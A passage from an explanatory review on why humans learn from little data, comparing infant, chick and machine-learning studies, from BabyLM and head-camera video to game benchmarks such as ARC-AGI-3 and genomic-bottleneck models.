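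Imitating childhood has helped less. Many entrants have ordered their training text from easy to hard, with no consistent benefit. In 2025 one division let a larger language model act as a teacher. The winner's network wrote endings for stories and learned from the teacher's grades, but it averaged only 54.4 on the language tasks. Another division added pictures, and no entry beat the organisers' own models. The organisers therefore dropped the separate divisions for teaching and pictures from the 2026 round, and added one in which a model learns English, Dutch and Chinese from a total of 100 million words (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*).

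Even the speech that children hear seems to give a network no special advantage. Researchers trained one network on 4.3 million words of conversation with children and an identical one on 4.3 million words of Wikipedia, and both got the same score on BLiMP. Only about a tenth of the words used to train the winning 2024 entry came from speech to children, while two thirds came from educational web pages and from textbooks and stories written by a larger language model.

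What adults say to children may matter little, so that any sensible text would do. Or such speech may help only a learner who can use the rest of the situation. The babies in Kuhl's experiment learned Mandarin sounds from a person in the room but not from a recording, and a grade from a language model is a poor substitute for that person.

### Three weeks through one child's eyes

Visual input is closer to most of what a baby experiences. *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases* (Orhan and Lake, 2024) used recordings from three children who wore head cameras, usually for an hour or two a week, from the age of six to eight months until they were two or two and a half. The recordings total 472 hours, of which 194 came from one child. At ten waking hours a day, 194 hours is less than three weeks of life.

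Their networks trained without labels, mainly by learning to give similar descriptions to different views of the same frame. The researchers then froze the weights and tested the networks on nine tasks, such as naming objects and places or marking which parts of a picture belong to which thing. In most cases they added a single layer and trained it on labelled pictures. They expressed each score as a percentage of what the same kind of network achieved after training on all of ImageNet.

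The network trained on one child's recordings averaged 70%, and the one trained on all three children's recordings scored the same. A network with random weights scored 19%. So a general method can extract a useful visual prior from a small sample of one child's life, without built-in knowledge of objects or places.

Training on a tenth of ImageNet, about 130,000 photographs, also gave a score of 70%. At the five frames a second that Orhan and Lake used, 194 hours of head-camera video come to about 3.5 million frames, so it took about 27 frames to match one photograph. This fits the suspicion that counting what a child sees exaggerates how much the child can learn from it. Variety doesn't explain the whole difference between frames and photographs, though, since 200 hours of short, varied YouTube clips raised the score only to 75%.

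The networks trained on head-camera video also gave too much weight to backgrounds. Orhan and Lake suggest that a learner may need to see objects against many backgrounds to tell the objects and backgrounds apart, but a toddler usually sees their cup in the same kitchen.

### Words and the things they name

In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) used 61 hours of the same child's recordings to test whether a network could learn words from what the child saw and heard. They paired some 600,000 frames with 37,500 transcribed utterances. The network learned to represent a frame and an utterance similarly if they had occurred together and differently if they had not. In the test, it had to choose which of four pictures matched a word such as "ball".

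Vong and colleagues' model matched 22 common words to frames from the child's recordings correctly 62% of the time, where guessing gives 25%. CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web, scored 67% on the same test. When Vong and colleagues shuffled the utterances so that they no longer matched the frames, their model's score fell to about chance. Lake told Scientific American that today's models "don't need as much input as they're getting" to generalise in a meaningful way.

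The network did worse with pictures from outside the child's experience. In a test of 64 words, using clean photographs of objects that were not in its training data, it chose correctly 35% of the time. That is better than guessing, but a two-year-old who knows the word "ball" can usually recognise a ball in a picture book.

Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) got much less encouraging results from a larger experiment, reported in *EgoBabyVLM*. They trained two kinds of network on BabyView, a collection of 863 hours of video from 31 children's head cameras, and separately on similar amounts of speech and pictures from other sources. Each test question offered two possible answers and used common and rare words from the network's own training data.

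Lin and colleagues also measured how well the speech in each collection matched the pictures. An existing network scored how well each utterance fitted its frame, then scored the utterances again after a random reshuffle. A match of 0 means the real pairs fit no better than random ones, and a match near 1 means the two are almost completely distinguishable. The scores are for the better of the two networks.

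| Training data | Match between words and pictures | Score (guessing gives 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Babies' head cameras | 0.01 | 53.6% |
| Adults' head cameras | 0.02 | 50.8% |
| Instructional videos | 0.19 | 56.1% |
| Captioned photographs | 0.92 | 66.5% |

Parents' words do not always match what the camera shows. They say "are you hungry?" while the camera points at the floor, and they talk about the dog after it has left the room. To test whether such mismatches caused the poor scores, Lin and colleagues attached some of the photograph captions to the wrong pictures. The score was 65.9% with a quarter of the captions wrong and still 61.2% with three-quarters wrong. It fell to chance only when all were wrong. These networks can therefore learn despite many mismatches, so either more than three-quarters of the speech in the babies' recordings is mismatched, or the recordings are hard to learn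 from for some other reason, such as blur from a moving head.

Both results can hold, because a network can learn to connect a few common words with familiar things in one home, as Vong's did, and still learn little that carries over to other pictures and rarer words. Babies do carry words over. Lin and colleagues suspect that babies use clues the networks did not, such as where the speaker is looking or pointing, and that they connect words with things that happened a moment earlier or are about to happen.

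Learning to match words with video frames didn't improve the networks' performance on language tests either. One text network trained on the BabyView transcripts scored 72.4% on tests of grammar and meaning before this training and 71.4% afterwards. The other fell from 58.8% to 54.6%. This is less surprising given that blind children learn to talk without seeing what the words name.

### Predicting the next moment

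Michael Frank, who worked on the Meta-led project with Lin, also took part in the most successful attempt so far to learn from baby video. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) tried to teach a network how things move, without using words.

The network gets one full frame from a video and scattered patches covering a tenth of a second frame, taken 150 to 450 milliseconds later. It has to fill in the rest of the second frame. The first frame shows what everything looks like, and the patches show how things have moved, so the network has to learn to combine appearance and motion.

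Aw and colleagues could then use the network for particular tasks without training it on them. To find where a cup ends and the table begins, they altered one patch of the picture as if that part of the cup had moved, and counted whatever moved with it in the network's prediction as part of the cup. They judged depth by comparing the views from two side-by-side cameras, since near things shift more between the views than far things.

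After training on 868 hours of baby video, about three months of waking life, the network was right more than 90% of the time about which of two points was farther away. It tracked moving points in real videos about as well as systems that had learned from labelled data, and it separated objects about as well as most such systems. It also predicted almost perfectly what happens when a hand pushes or lifts one of two objects. This test was lenient, because a prediction counted as correct if it was closer to the real outcome than the starting picture was.

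Training on only 132 hours from one child gave similar results on most tasks. So did a single pass through that child's recordings in order of age, shuffled only within spans of a day or less. The single-pass result is unusual because networks often forget what they learned earlier when the training data changes, as Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield's did. A network can evidently learn from a child's experience in the order it happened, at least when learning how things move.

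This is good evidence that a short stretch of childhood contains enough information to teach a lot about objects and space. It is weaker evidence that an ordinary learning method is enough. V-JEPA2, a leading video model, came close to a perfect score on the physics test after its usual training on internet video, but not after training on the baby recordings. Aw and colleagues' own network also did much worse when they hid equal shares of both frames. The children's recordings were the same each time, so the difference came from the method.

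The researchers also designed the procedures for querying the network, and they suggest that evolution might have given babies something similar, fixed circuits that read out depth or the edges of objects. On their account, a child inherits the learning machinery and a few such procedures but learns all the content. Evolution would then have to provide less than Spelke's core knowledge requires. The network has no names or categories for things, and because it compares only two frames, it can't remember an object that has gone out of sight.

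### Blurred sight first

Newborns see blurred, low-contrast images with little colour. The networks described so far learned from ordinary video, which is clearer than what a young baby sees. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) found that poor early vision can help.

Researchers collected measurements of how sharpness, contrast and colour vision develop from birth to age 25, and altered a network's training pictures to match. Each pass through the pictures represented two months of development. They then tested the networks on pictures that combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another, like those that Huber and colleagues showed to children. A network trained in the usual way on 1.5 million labelled photographs chose the shape 34% of the time. Networks trained on the developmental sequence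 chose it 70% to 90% of the time, depending on the settings, and adults chose it about 96% of the time. The network that chose the shape 70% of the time was also slightly better than the usual one at naming ordinary pictures, but stronger preferences for shape reduced accuracy somewhat.

When Lu and colleagues used the same degrees of blur, contrast and colour in random order, the preference for shape was weaker. Contrast mattered most, because faint textures vanish at low contrast while outlines survive. Developing contrast alone raised the preference to 73%, while developing blur alone raised it only to 41%. Timing also matters, since Achille's networks never recovered from a long period of blur.

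Smith and colleagues showed that toddlers who attend to shape learn object names faster, so attention to shape is a plausible route from early experience to quick learning. Inheritance and experience are hard to separate here, because the genome presumably sets much of the timing of a baby's eye and brain development, and that timing determines what the baby can learn from.

Lu and colleagues used far more varied pictures than a baby sees. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (Cai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to head-camera video from infants. Networks that began with grey, blurred frames in their natural order, then moved on to standard training, recognised objects and judged depth better than networks given standard training throughout. In BabyLM, by contrast, putting text in order from easy to hard has not reliably helped.

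### What a baby expects of others

Babies also learn about people, which is harder to do from video. The Baby Intuitions Benchmark tests infants and machines on the same short animations of a simple shape moving around a grid. In one, the shape repeatedly goes to one of two objects, and then the objects swap places. A viewer who thinks the shape wants that object will expect it to go to the object's new position. In another, the shape goes round an obstacle, which then disappears. A viewer who thinks the shape was trying to reach something will expect it to go straight there.

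Gala Stojnić, Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues (2023), in *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, concluded that 11-month-olds had both expectations because the infants looked longer when the shape did otherwise. They also trained several neural networks on thousands of similar animations in which the shapes behaved sensibly, then measured each network's prediction errors on the surprising and unsurprising endings. The networks did not reproduce the infants' expectations.

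Unlike the other machines in this section, these networks had nothing resembling a baby's experience. An 11-month-old has spent more than 3,000 waking hours among people who reach for things. The result shows that thousands of animations are a poor substitute for those hours, but not whether a network trained on such experience would also fail. Looking times from one laboratory also call for some caution, since other infant experiments have failed to replicate.

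Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2022) then wrote a program that got nearly all the answers right on most of the tasks. It works much like Kemp's marble model and can learn an agent's preferences from a few observations, but its designers built in the assumption that agents have goals and pursue them efficiently. Babies might inherit this assumption or acquire it in their first eleven months by watching their parents.

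### Chicks in a world with one object

A baby has always seen more than the researchers recorded, so a network trained on the recordings might fail because of missing data. Researchers can avoid most of this problem by using chicks, which can walk on their first day and don't need a parent. This lets researchers hatch the chicks in darkness and control everything they see.

Justin Wood raised 35 chicks in this way, each alone in a chamber with screens on two walls. For the first week, each chick saw only one object, a virtual one that turned back and forth through 60 degrees every six seconds. It could make about 100,000 swings in a week, though the chick slept through some of them. Chicks become attached to whatever they see first, so in the second week Wood could show the familiar object on one screen and a new one on the other and measure where the chick spent its time. The chicks recognised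 their object from the familiar angle and from 11 new ones, even when the new view differed more from what they had seen, pixel by pixel, than the unfamiliar object did.

In *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a simulation of what the chicks saw. They built a copy of the chamber in a video-game engine, moved a virtual camera around it as a chick might, and recorded 10,000 pictures. The networks started from random weights and learned from these pictures alone, without labels. Like the chicks, they learned to recognise the object from new angles.

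Some of the networks learned to treat pictures that came close together in time as views of the same thing. This method suits the chamber because a smoothly turning object looks slightly different from one moment to the next, so a network that learns to describe neighbouring views alike learns to ignore the angle. These networks also did well and badly on the same angles as the chicks. Chicks seem to depend on smooth change too. In 2018 Justin Wood and Samantha Wood reported that chicks raised with an object that did not change smoothly were worse at recognising it from new angles.

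These results undermine the common argument that newborns must inherit their ability to recognise objects because they have seen too little to learn it. Seeing one object for a week was enough for a general learning method. But the networks were tested with the help of labels, which the chicks did not have. After training, the researchers fitted a simple classifier to labelled pictures of the test objects, then used its performance on other test pictures to measure what the networks had learned. The chicks had to use what they had learned to decide where to go.

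Machines failed when they had to do more of what chicks do. In *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation Across Animals and Machines* (2024), Manju Garimella and colleagues raised chicks with one object against one background, and the chicks later recognised it against new backgrounds and from new angles. The researchers also put simulated chicks, each controlled by one of several learning programs, in a virtual copy of the chamber where they could move about. None of the simulated chicks solved the task, because what they learned was tied to the background. Orhan and Lake's networks had a milder version of the same problem.

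Missing images can't explain this failure as they might with baby video, so the chicks must have had a better learning method, an inherited prior, or both. Separate evidence supports an inherited prior. Giorgio Vallortigara and colleagues found in 2005 that newly hatched chicks with no visual experience preferred to approach dots that moved like an animal over dots that moved in other ways. Imprinting is itself an inherited readiness to learn about whatever is nearby.

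It is hard to say how far this applies to people. A chick has to follow its mother within hours of hatching, so evolution may have given it more visual knowledge than it gave a human baby, whose parents carry it around for a year.

### How much of a childhood the machines got

The recordings cover a small fraction of a child's life. A two-year-old who is awake ten hours a day has been awake for about 7,300 hours. Orhan and Lake's experiment used 194 hours of video, less than 3% of that, and Vong's used 61 hours, less than 1%. More video would probably help. In 2023 Orhan trained networks of different sizes on up to 5,000 hours of video, much of it from head cameras, and varied the sharpness of the pictures. From the trend, Orhan estimated that a network with 2.5 billion weights, trained on 20,000 hours of sharp video, would name ordinary photographs about as well as people do. Twenty thousand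 hours is roughly the waking life of a five-year-old. The estimate extrapolates to four times as much video as the experiment used, but the network would need no special knowledge of objects and would be far smaller than a brain, which has something like 100 trillion connections.

More hours of video would still lack what a camera can't record, such as touch and the child's own choices. The lack of conversation is probably a bigger loss, since a toddler who points and says "da?" hears the object's name when it asks. A network trained on the recording gets the same word without having asked for it. Garimella's simulated chicks could act and still failed, so being able to move around is not enough to close the gap, but the chicks had nobody to answer them.

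The tests are also an imperfect check on the hypothesis, because naming photographs, separating objects and spotting bad grammar show what a network has already learned. To find out whether childhood experience speeds up later learning, researchers would have to teach the trained network something new and count how many examples it needs. They could show it one strangely shaped object with an invented name, as Smith and colleagues did with toddlers, ask which other objects share the name, and compare its answers with those of a network of the same design trained on something else.

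## Pre-trained machines and people compared on unfamiliar tasks

Researchers have taught new tasks to machines that had already learned from far more experience than a child has, and measured how much practice the machines needed. If people learn quickly because they have a large prior, a machine with a large enough prior should need about as little practice as a person does, even with an ordinary learning method. Games are convenient for this test because researchers can invent new ones and count every move.

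### Atari games from a blank start

In 2015 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind reported that a network called DQN had learned 49 Atari video games from the picture on the screen and the score. It began training on each game with random weights. In more than half of the games it reached at least 75% of a professional games tester's score. But it had practised each game for about 38 days of playing time, roughly 450 times as long as the tester, who had practised for about two hours.

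Other researchers then limited machines to the tester's two hours. In the Atari 100k test, a program starts from random weights and gets 100,000 actions in each of 26 games, or a little under two hours per game. EfficientZero V2, which Shengjie Wang and colleagues published in 2024, learns to predict how a game will respond and plans by trying out moves in those predictions. Its median score was about 129, on a scale where random play scores 0 and the tester scores 100.

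Scores on individual games varied widely around that median, and machines without prior knowledge did much better where feedback was frequent. EfficientZero V2 scored about 400 points in Breakout, a bat-and-ball game in which the tester got about 30. In Private Eye, where a detective has to catch thieves and return what they stole, it scored about 100 and the tester about 69,600. Breakout gives points almost constantly and rewards fast, exact movement, so the machine's lead there may owe as much to reflexes as to quick learning. Points are rare in Private Eye, and a player who has never heard of thieves or stolen goods has little reason to look for them.

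### Examples in the input

Pre-training first looked like a substitute for practice in 2020, when Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI introduced GPT-3. They tested how well it learned in context from up to about 100 solved examples of each task. GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers almost without error and use an invented word sensibly after reading one definition. Larger versions of the model gained more from the examples than smaller ones. But GPT-3 did no better than guessing when asked whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences.

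Most of those tasks resembled things on the web, so the examples may only have shown GPT-3 which familiar task to perform. In 2022 Sewon Min and colleagues gave language models examples with randomly chosen answers, so that a positive film review might be labelled "negative". Accuracy on many classification tasks hardly fell, although it should have fallen a lot if the models were learning from the answers. To test whether pre-training helps a machine learn, researchers need tasks that the machine can't already know.

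### The same new games for people and models

Two groups of researchers used small games made from a list of objects and rules. Coloured squares move around a grid, and players must work out which colour kills them, which ones they can push and what counts as winning. The squares have no recognisable meaning, and neither do the blocks that replaced keys and spikes in Dubey's game.

Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, gave ten of these games to 120 people and several programs. In nine of the ten, the median player without help finished all four levels within ten lives. A reinforcement-learning program that started from random weights didn't finish a single level in ten lives. They also prompted Llama 3.1 70B, a language model, to reason in steps and keep notes. It never finished more than the first level of any game, and in seven games it often failed to finish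 that level.

Llama 3.1 had trained on trillions of words, so a great deal of text was not enough to make it learn games quickly.

A third program learned about as fast as people and solved all ten games. Its designers had built in the basic concepts of such games, including the kinds of object, what can happen when two things collide, and the ways to win or lose. The program kept 20 candidate sets of rules, revised them as evidence came in, and planned its moves using the most likely set. Even a game with five kinds of object has more than 10<sup>20</sup> possible sets of rules, but the program treated simple ones as more likely from the start. Since programmers supplied its prior, quick learning alone doesn't show where a learner's prior came from.

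Colas and colleagues also found that the median number of attempts people needed fell from 4 to 2.25 when they first read a message from someone who had already played. Players therefore needed less practice with advice than with their prior knowledge alone.

Newer language models do much better at such games. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared 32 adults, who each learned six games in a brain scanner, with eight models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families. Developers had trained these models to reason at length before answering, usually by rewarding them for solving problems in areas such as mathematics and programming. The models received the positions of the squares as text, with some general hints about grid games. They kept a record of their earlier moves and reasoning, but their weights didn't change.

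The researchers counted how many moves each player made before first winning a level, then measured the distance between each machine's distribution of counts and the human one, where 0 means no difference. DeepSeek V4-Pro had a distance of 0.28, and the least human-like of the eight models had 0.65. Two programs that learned each game from scratch had distances of 3.07 and 3.22. One of them was EfficientZero V2, which had beaten the tester at Breakout.

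People solved 75% of the levels, the best model 65% and the smallest model 11%. These rates aren't strictly comparable, because people had 60 seconds on each level, while the models had a fixed budget of moves and had to win a level twice to advance.

The models also often learned less from winning than people did. After their first win on a level, people needed a median of 32 moves to win it again, and the models needed between 45 and 88. Many of the models repeated the sequence of moves that had worked, including the detours, even after writing down a shorter route. The larger models did this less.

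Botos and colleagues fed each network a description of what a person saw at each moment of play, then used the network's activity to predict that person's brain activity. The best correlations were in visual areas, at about 0.07 to 0.10, which is low but normal for this kind of study. Networks that had learned the games from scratch stayed below 0.015. A language model with random weights did six to seven times worse than the same model after training, so the match depended on what the model had learned.

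But this is weak evidence that people and models learn the same way, because the predictions were almost as good when the researchers deleted 90% of the game's history, which a learner would need. The brain and the model seem to represent the current state of a game similarly, but the scans don't show whether they also work out its rules similarly.

The newer models had training in reasoning, and the set-up of their experiment also let them keep their reasoning from earlier moves. Either difference from the Llama experiment could explain why they learned so much faster than Llama.

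### ARC-AGI-3

The most demanding comparison so far comes from *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), which introduced 135 puzzle games, 110 of them private. François Chollet and Mike Knoop set up the foundation to measure how well AI copes with new problems. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nobody explains what the keys do or what the goal is. Each game has at least six levels, starting with an easy one, and later levels require the player to combine what they have learned.

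The designers tried to exclude cultural knowledge. The games contain no letters, numbers or pictures of familiar things such as keys, and no conventions such as green for "go". Players need only what Spelke calls core knowledge, for example that objects persist, that some things pursue goals and that balls bounce. Many of the advantages childhood might give are therefore of little use, although participants had presumably pressed arrow keys before.

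The score depends on the number of actions a player takes. If the median person finishes a level in *h* actions and the machine takes *a*, the machine's score for that level is

(*h* / *a*)<sup>2</sup>

up to a limit slightly above full marks. A machine that takes twice as many actions as the median person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more than earlier ones. In a game with six levels, the first is worth 1/21 of the total, so a machine that finished only the first level of every game, in twice the usual number of actions, would score about 1.2%.

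This measures data efficiency within a task almost directly, because each action shows the player one more consequence of the rules. It does not count thinking time.

The human figures come from 486 members of the public, whom the foundation tested in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game once, in 90-minute sessions. The foundation calls every game solvable by humans because it included only games that at least two people finished. But ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that players finished only 145 of 342 attempts (42%) at the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones. All ten players finished one game, but only 2 of 14 finished another.

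The median also covers only the people who completed the level. A machine that scores 100% has therefore finished every level about as efficiently as a typical person who succeeded, which is much better than most people would do across all the games. The foundation first used the second-best player as its standard, but changed to the median because one lucky early move could decide a score.

When the ARC-AGI-3 games came out in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.2%. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 0.43% for GPT-5.5. That spring it was reasonable to think people had a lasting advantage. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* attributed the advantage to lived experience, a popular form of the developmental account. It also quoted Julian Togelius and colleagues, who wrote that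 a language model facing an unfamiliar game would almost certainly fail.

The advantage disappeared within months. ARC Prize's *Results* lists scores of 7.8% for GPT-5.6, released in early July, and 30% for Claude Opus 5, released later that month. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in September, and GPT-6.2 scored 100% in November.

GPT-6 Astra also needed less experience than people did. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. While playing, it kept notes in its own compact shorthand on where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next. Models that worked out the rules generally went on to play about as efficiently as people, although ARC Prize had expected machines to need far more exploration than people even when they solved a game.

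Astra's thinking was expensive. Its best run cost about $18,800 for 55 games, or $340 a game, while the foundation paid its human players about $13 for each game they tried. Astra's advantage was that it needed less experience, which is what matters for the question of why people learn from so few examples.

The ARC-AGI-3 games are also small and have fixed rules. Togelius and colleagues proposed a broader test, in which a machine would learn each of the 100 most popular commercial games in about the time a person takes. We can't tell from the ARC-AGI-3 scores whether a machine could do that.

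### Two harnesses, two scores

The 99.9% depends on which harness ARC Prize used, meaning the software that passes information between Astra and the games. The foundation's standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes in its replies and discards the longer private reasoning behind each move. The other harness, called the provider adapter, uses the developer's own settings, which preserve the private reasoning from one move to the next and condense the record when it gets too long. The table gives scores for four models with each harness.

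| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard scores for the last three models come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, who reported the foundation's results of 4 December.

OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a six-level game in which no leading model had got past the first level. With its reasoning preserved, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet replied that settings available to every customer are fair, but a harness built for the benchmark is not.

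Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the software with the result. The gap between the scores is large, but the adapter contains no information about the games, so Astra either already had its knowledge of them or gained it by playing. The adapter is also the fairer condition for a comparison with people, who remember why they made their last move. The standard harness is more like asking someone to play with severe amnesia and a notebook. The gap does show that a good prior isn't enough for quick learning, because a learner also has to keep track of the evidence and its own reasoning about it.

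Smaller systems can make up for some of this by keeping records. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) ran an agent using an openly available language model on a single graphics card. The agent kept files of the rules it had confirmed, the ideas it had ruled out and the small programs it had written. It scored 75.6% on a public leaderboard, and Frieder did not train the model's weights on the test games.

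### How new were the games to the models?

A high score on a new game means less if the machine has practised on thousands of similar ones. The ARC Prize Foundation believes this happened with its two earlier tests, which used grid puzzles without interaction. Developers can generate similar puzzles with a model, check the solutions automatically, train on the reasoning that succeeded, and repeat the process millions of times. The foundation's evidence includes a run in which Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' usual code for colours, although the prompt had not mentioned it.

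The designers made the private ARC-AGI-3 games unlike the public ones to prevent this. But developers don't publish everything they train on, so outsiders can't tell how many similar games were in Astra's training data.

Such practice wouldn't make the result irrelevant to human learning, but it would change which kind of experience explains it. Lake and Baroni's network learned new invented languages from a few examples because it had practised on 100,000 others, and Astra may have learned to explore new games in much the same way. Most of the people tested in San Francisco had probably played games before, too.

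Broad pre-training alone doesn't produce the ability to learn unfamiliar tasks. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, released in November, solved 82% of the second set of grid puzzles but scored 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8%, and both models were also trained on enormous amounts of data. The leading models may do better because they are larger, practised more on tasks with feedback or keep better track of long games, but the published scores don't separate these explanations.

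### Games where common sense misleads

People still had an advantage in one respect in *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote 20 text games with hidden rules, some of which contradict ordinary expectations. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted and working hard does not, so strong prior assumptions about offices are a handicap. Players tried each game five times, or ten if it was hard, and could use what they had learned in earlier attempts.

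The researchers tested eleven models with the same harness: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max. They also ran Opus 5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. Between 21 and 30 college students played each game without AI tools or programs. In the table, 100 is roughly the best possible score, and the gain is the average improvement from early to late attempts.

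| Player | Best attempt | Average attempt | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | 27.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 |
| Average of all students | 43.6 | 31.2 | 10.4 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 | 9.2 |

Li and colleagues emphasise that the top students scored higher than any machine. But they picked the best of more than 20 students separately for each game, using the same score they then reported. The machines' scores are averages over three runs. Picking the best of the eleven models in each game would also have raised the machines' figure. The average student did worse than ten of the eleven models, and three models (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5) had a higher average across their attempts than the best students did.

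The top three students varied their moves more than agents running Opus 5 did in the ten games that stayed the same from one attempt to the next. After an attempt that went worse than the one before, students set a new personal best on the next attempt 33% of the time and the agents 22%, though there were only 39 such cases for the students. In a game about combining gems, one agent saw a single combination fail and wrote itself a rule never to combine gems of that grade. It then repeated a plan worth 426 points out of a possible 791. The agents did better when a game needed exact calculation or a long sequence of steps.

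Half of the games changed their characters or layout on every attempt but kept the same rules. Some models had learned which actions worked but not why. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.9 points per attempt when nothing changed, but by only 2.2 when the characters or layout changed. Claude Opus 5's improvement fell only from 4.1 to 3.5. In one game, players had to learn what different bosses liked. Opus 5 applied a rule from earlier bosses to new ones, while Sonnet 5 tested each boss from scratch.

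### Where the machines' priors came from

These results strongly support the mechanism behind developmental pre-training. A machine that has learned enough beforehand can learn an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than a person needs, with no change to its weights. Machines without prior training needed orders of magnitude more practice on similar games. This makes it more plausible that people learn a new task quickly because of what they bring to it, and that they don't need a special method for learning it.

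The machines are a poor guide to whether people also acquired their prior from experience. Much of their training data is human writing, by people who already expected objects to persist and other people to have goals. A network can absorb those expectations from text whether the writers inherited them or learned them as babies. The success of Colas's program, whose designers wrote its prior by hand, shows that a learner can be just as quick without acquiring its prior from experience.

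The kind of experience also differs. Llama 3.1 had far more text than any person and learned almost nothing in ten lives, while models trained further on problems with checkable answers learned about as fast as people. Faisal reports that a network with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 36% on the second set of grid puzzles, ahead of some much larger language models. If practice at solving problems matters more than reading, the closest childhood equivalent may be play, where a child tries something and finds out at once whether it works. But nobody outside the companies knows how many problems the leading models practised on, so researchers can't compare that practice with a child's.

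The machines' success is also little evidence that they match people's data efficiency over a lifetime. At the average rate in the recorded homes, a 30-year-old has heard about 190 million words, and Llama 3.1 trained on about 60,000 times as many. The BabyLM networks, which trained on about as many words as a child hears, could not reliably learn from examples in their input. So far, machines have matched people's speed on new tasks only after more training than a person could get through.

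## Inheritance, brain size and learning method as explanations

The machines that learned new games as quickly as people had first trained on far more data than anyone encounters in a lifetime. So even if people owe their fast learning to a prior they acquired in childhood, something else must have let them acquire it from so little data. The rival explanations are inheritance, brain size, a better learning method, teaching, and the learner's choice of what to look at. If one of these advantages were strong enough, it could explain fast learning by itself, and early experience would matter much less.

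### What a genome can carry

Many animals can do difficult things soon after birth. A colt walks within hours, a spider is born ready to hunt, and a squirrel can jump from tree to tree within months. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, argues that such animals have had too little time to learn these skills, so most of what they do must come from the genome. For example, closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of very different shapes, and a mouse raised by a foster mother of another species still digs like its biological parents.

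Zador thinks inherited wiring also makes learning fast, because it gives the animal a scaffold to build on. When rat pups first explore outside the nest, cells in the hippocampus already respond to particular places. The rat inherits the tendency to form a map and learns what the map contains. Zador suggests that people inherit similar scaffolds for faces and language.

The size of the genome limits how detailed the scaffold can be. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, and each can hold two bits, so it can store about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Zador estimates that the brain has 10<sup>11</sup> neurons with about 1,000 connections each. Picking out one neuron from 10<sup>11</sup> takes log<sub>2</sub>(10<sup>11</sup>), or about 37 bits, so a full list of the connections would take 3.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits. This is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, and much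 of the genome has nothing to do with the brain.

The genome must therefore contain rules for wiring a brain, not a list of connections. A rule as short as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" is enough to wire a grid of any size. *The Genomic Code* (2024) likewise describes the genome as a compressed model from which each new organism develops.

Even within this limit, inheritance could help explain how people learn from little data. The genome's 750 megabytes are about 15 times the information in all the words an average child hears by the age of twelve, and a few well-chosen assumptions can save a learner a lot of data. The program that learned handwritten letters needed only five alphabets because its designers had built in the assumption that people write by moving a pen. But the genome can't contain much detail about any one subject, and it contains nothing about new things. It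 might prepare a baby to expect solid objects, as Spelke believes, but not to know what a steering wheel does.

Zador also says that people spend more time learning than perhaps any other animal, which makes colts and spiders a poor guide to human learning. A species that could rely on its genome for most of what it needed would gain little from such a long childhood.

### Networks with a genome

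Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested whether a small genome can produce a competent network. They took a network that recognises handwritten digits and gave each of its neurons a label of ten binary digits. A much smaller network served as the genome and calculated the strength of the connection between two neurons from their labels.

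The researchers trained the large network briefly, then adjusted the genome to reproduce the new weights as closely as possible. They rebuilt the large network from the genome and repeated the cycle 500 times. The large network had 636,010 weights and the genome had 1,973, or 322 times fewer. A network freshly built from this genome recognised 94% of digits before any training, compared with 98% for a fully trained one. Another network, which sorted colour photographs into ten categories, was built from a genome 92 times smaller than the network. It classified 76% of photographs correctly before any training, compared with 89% after full training.

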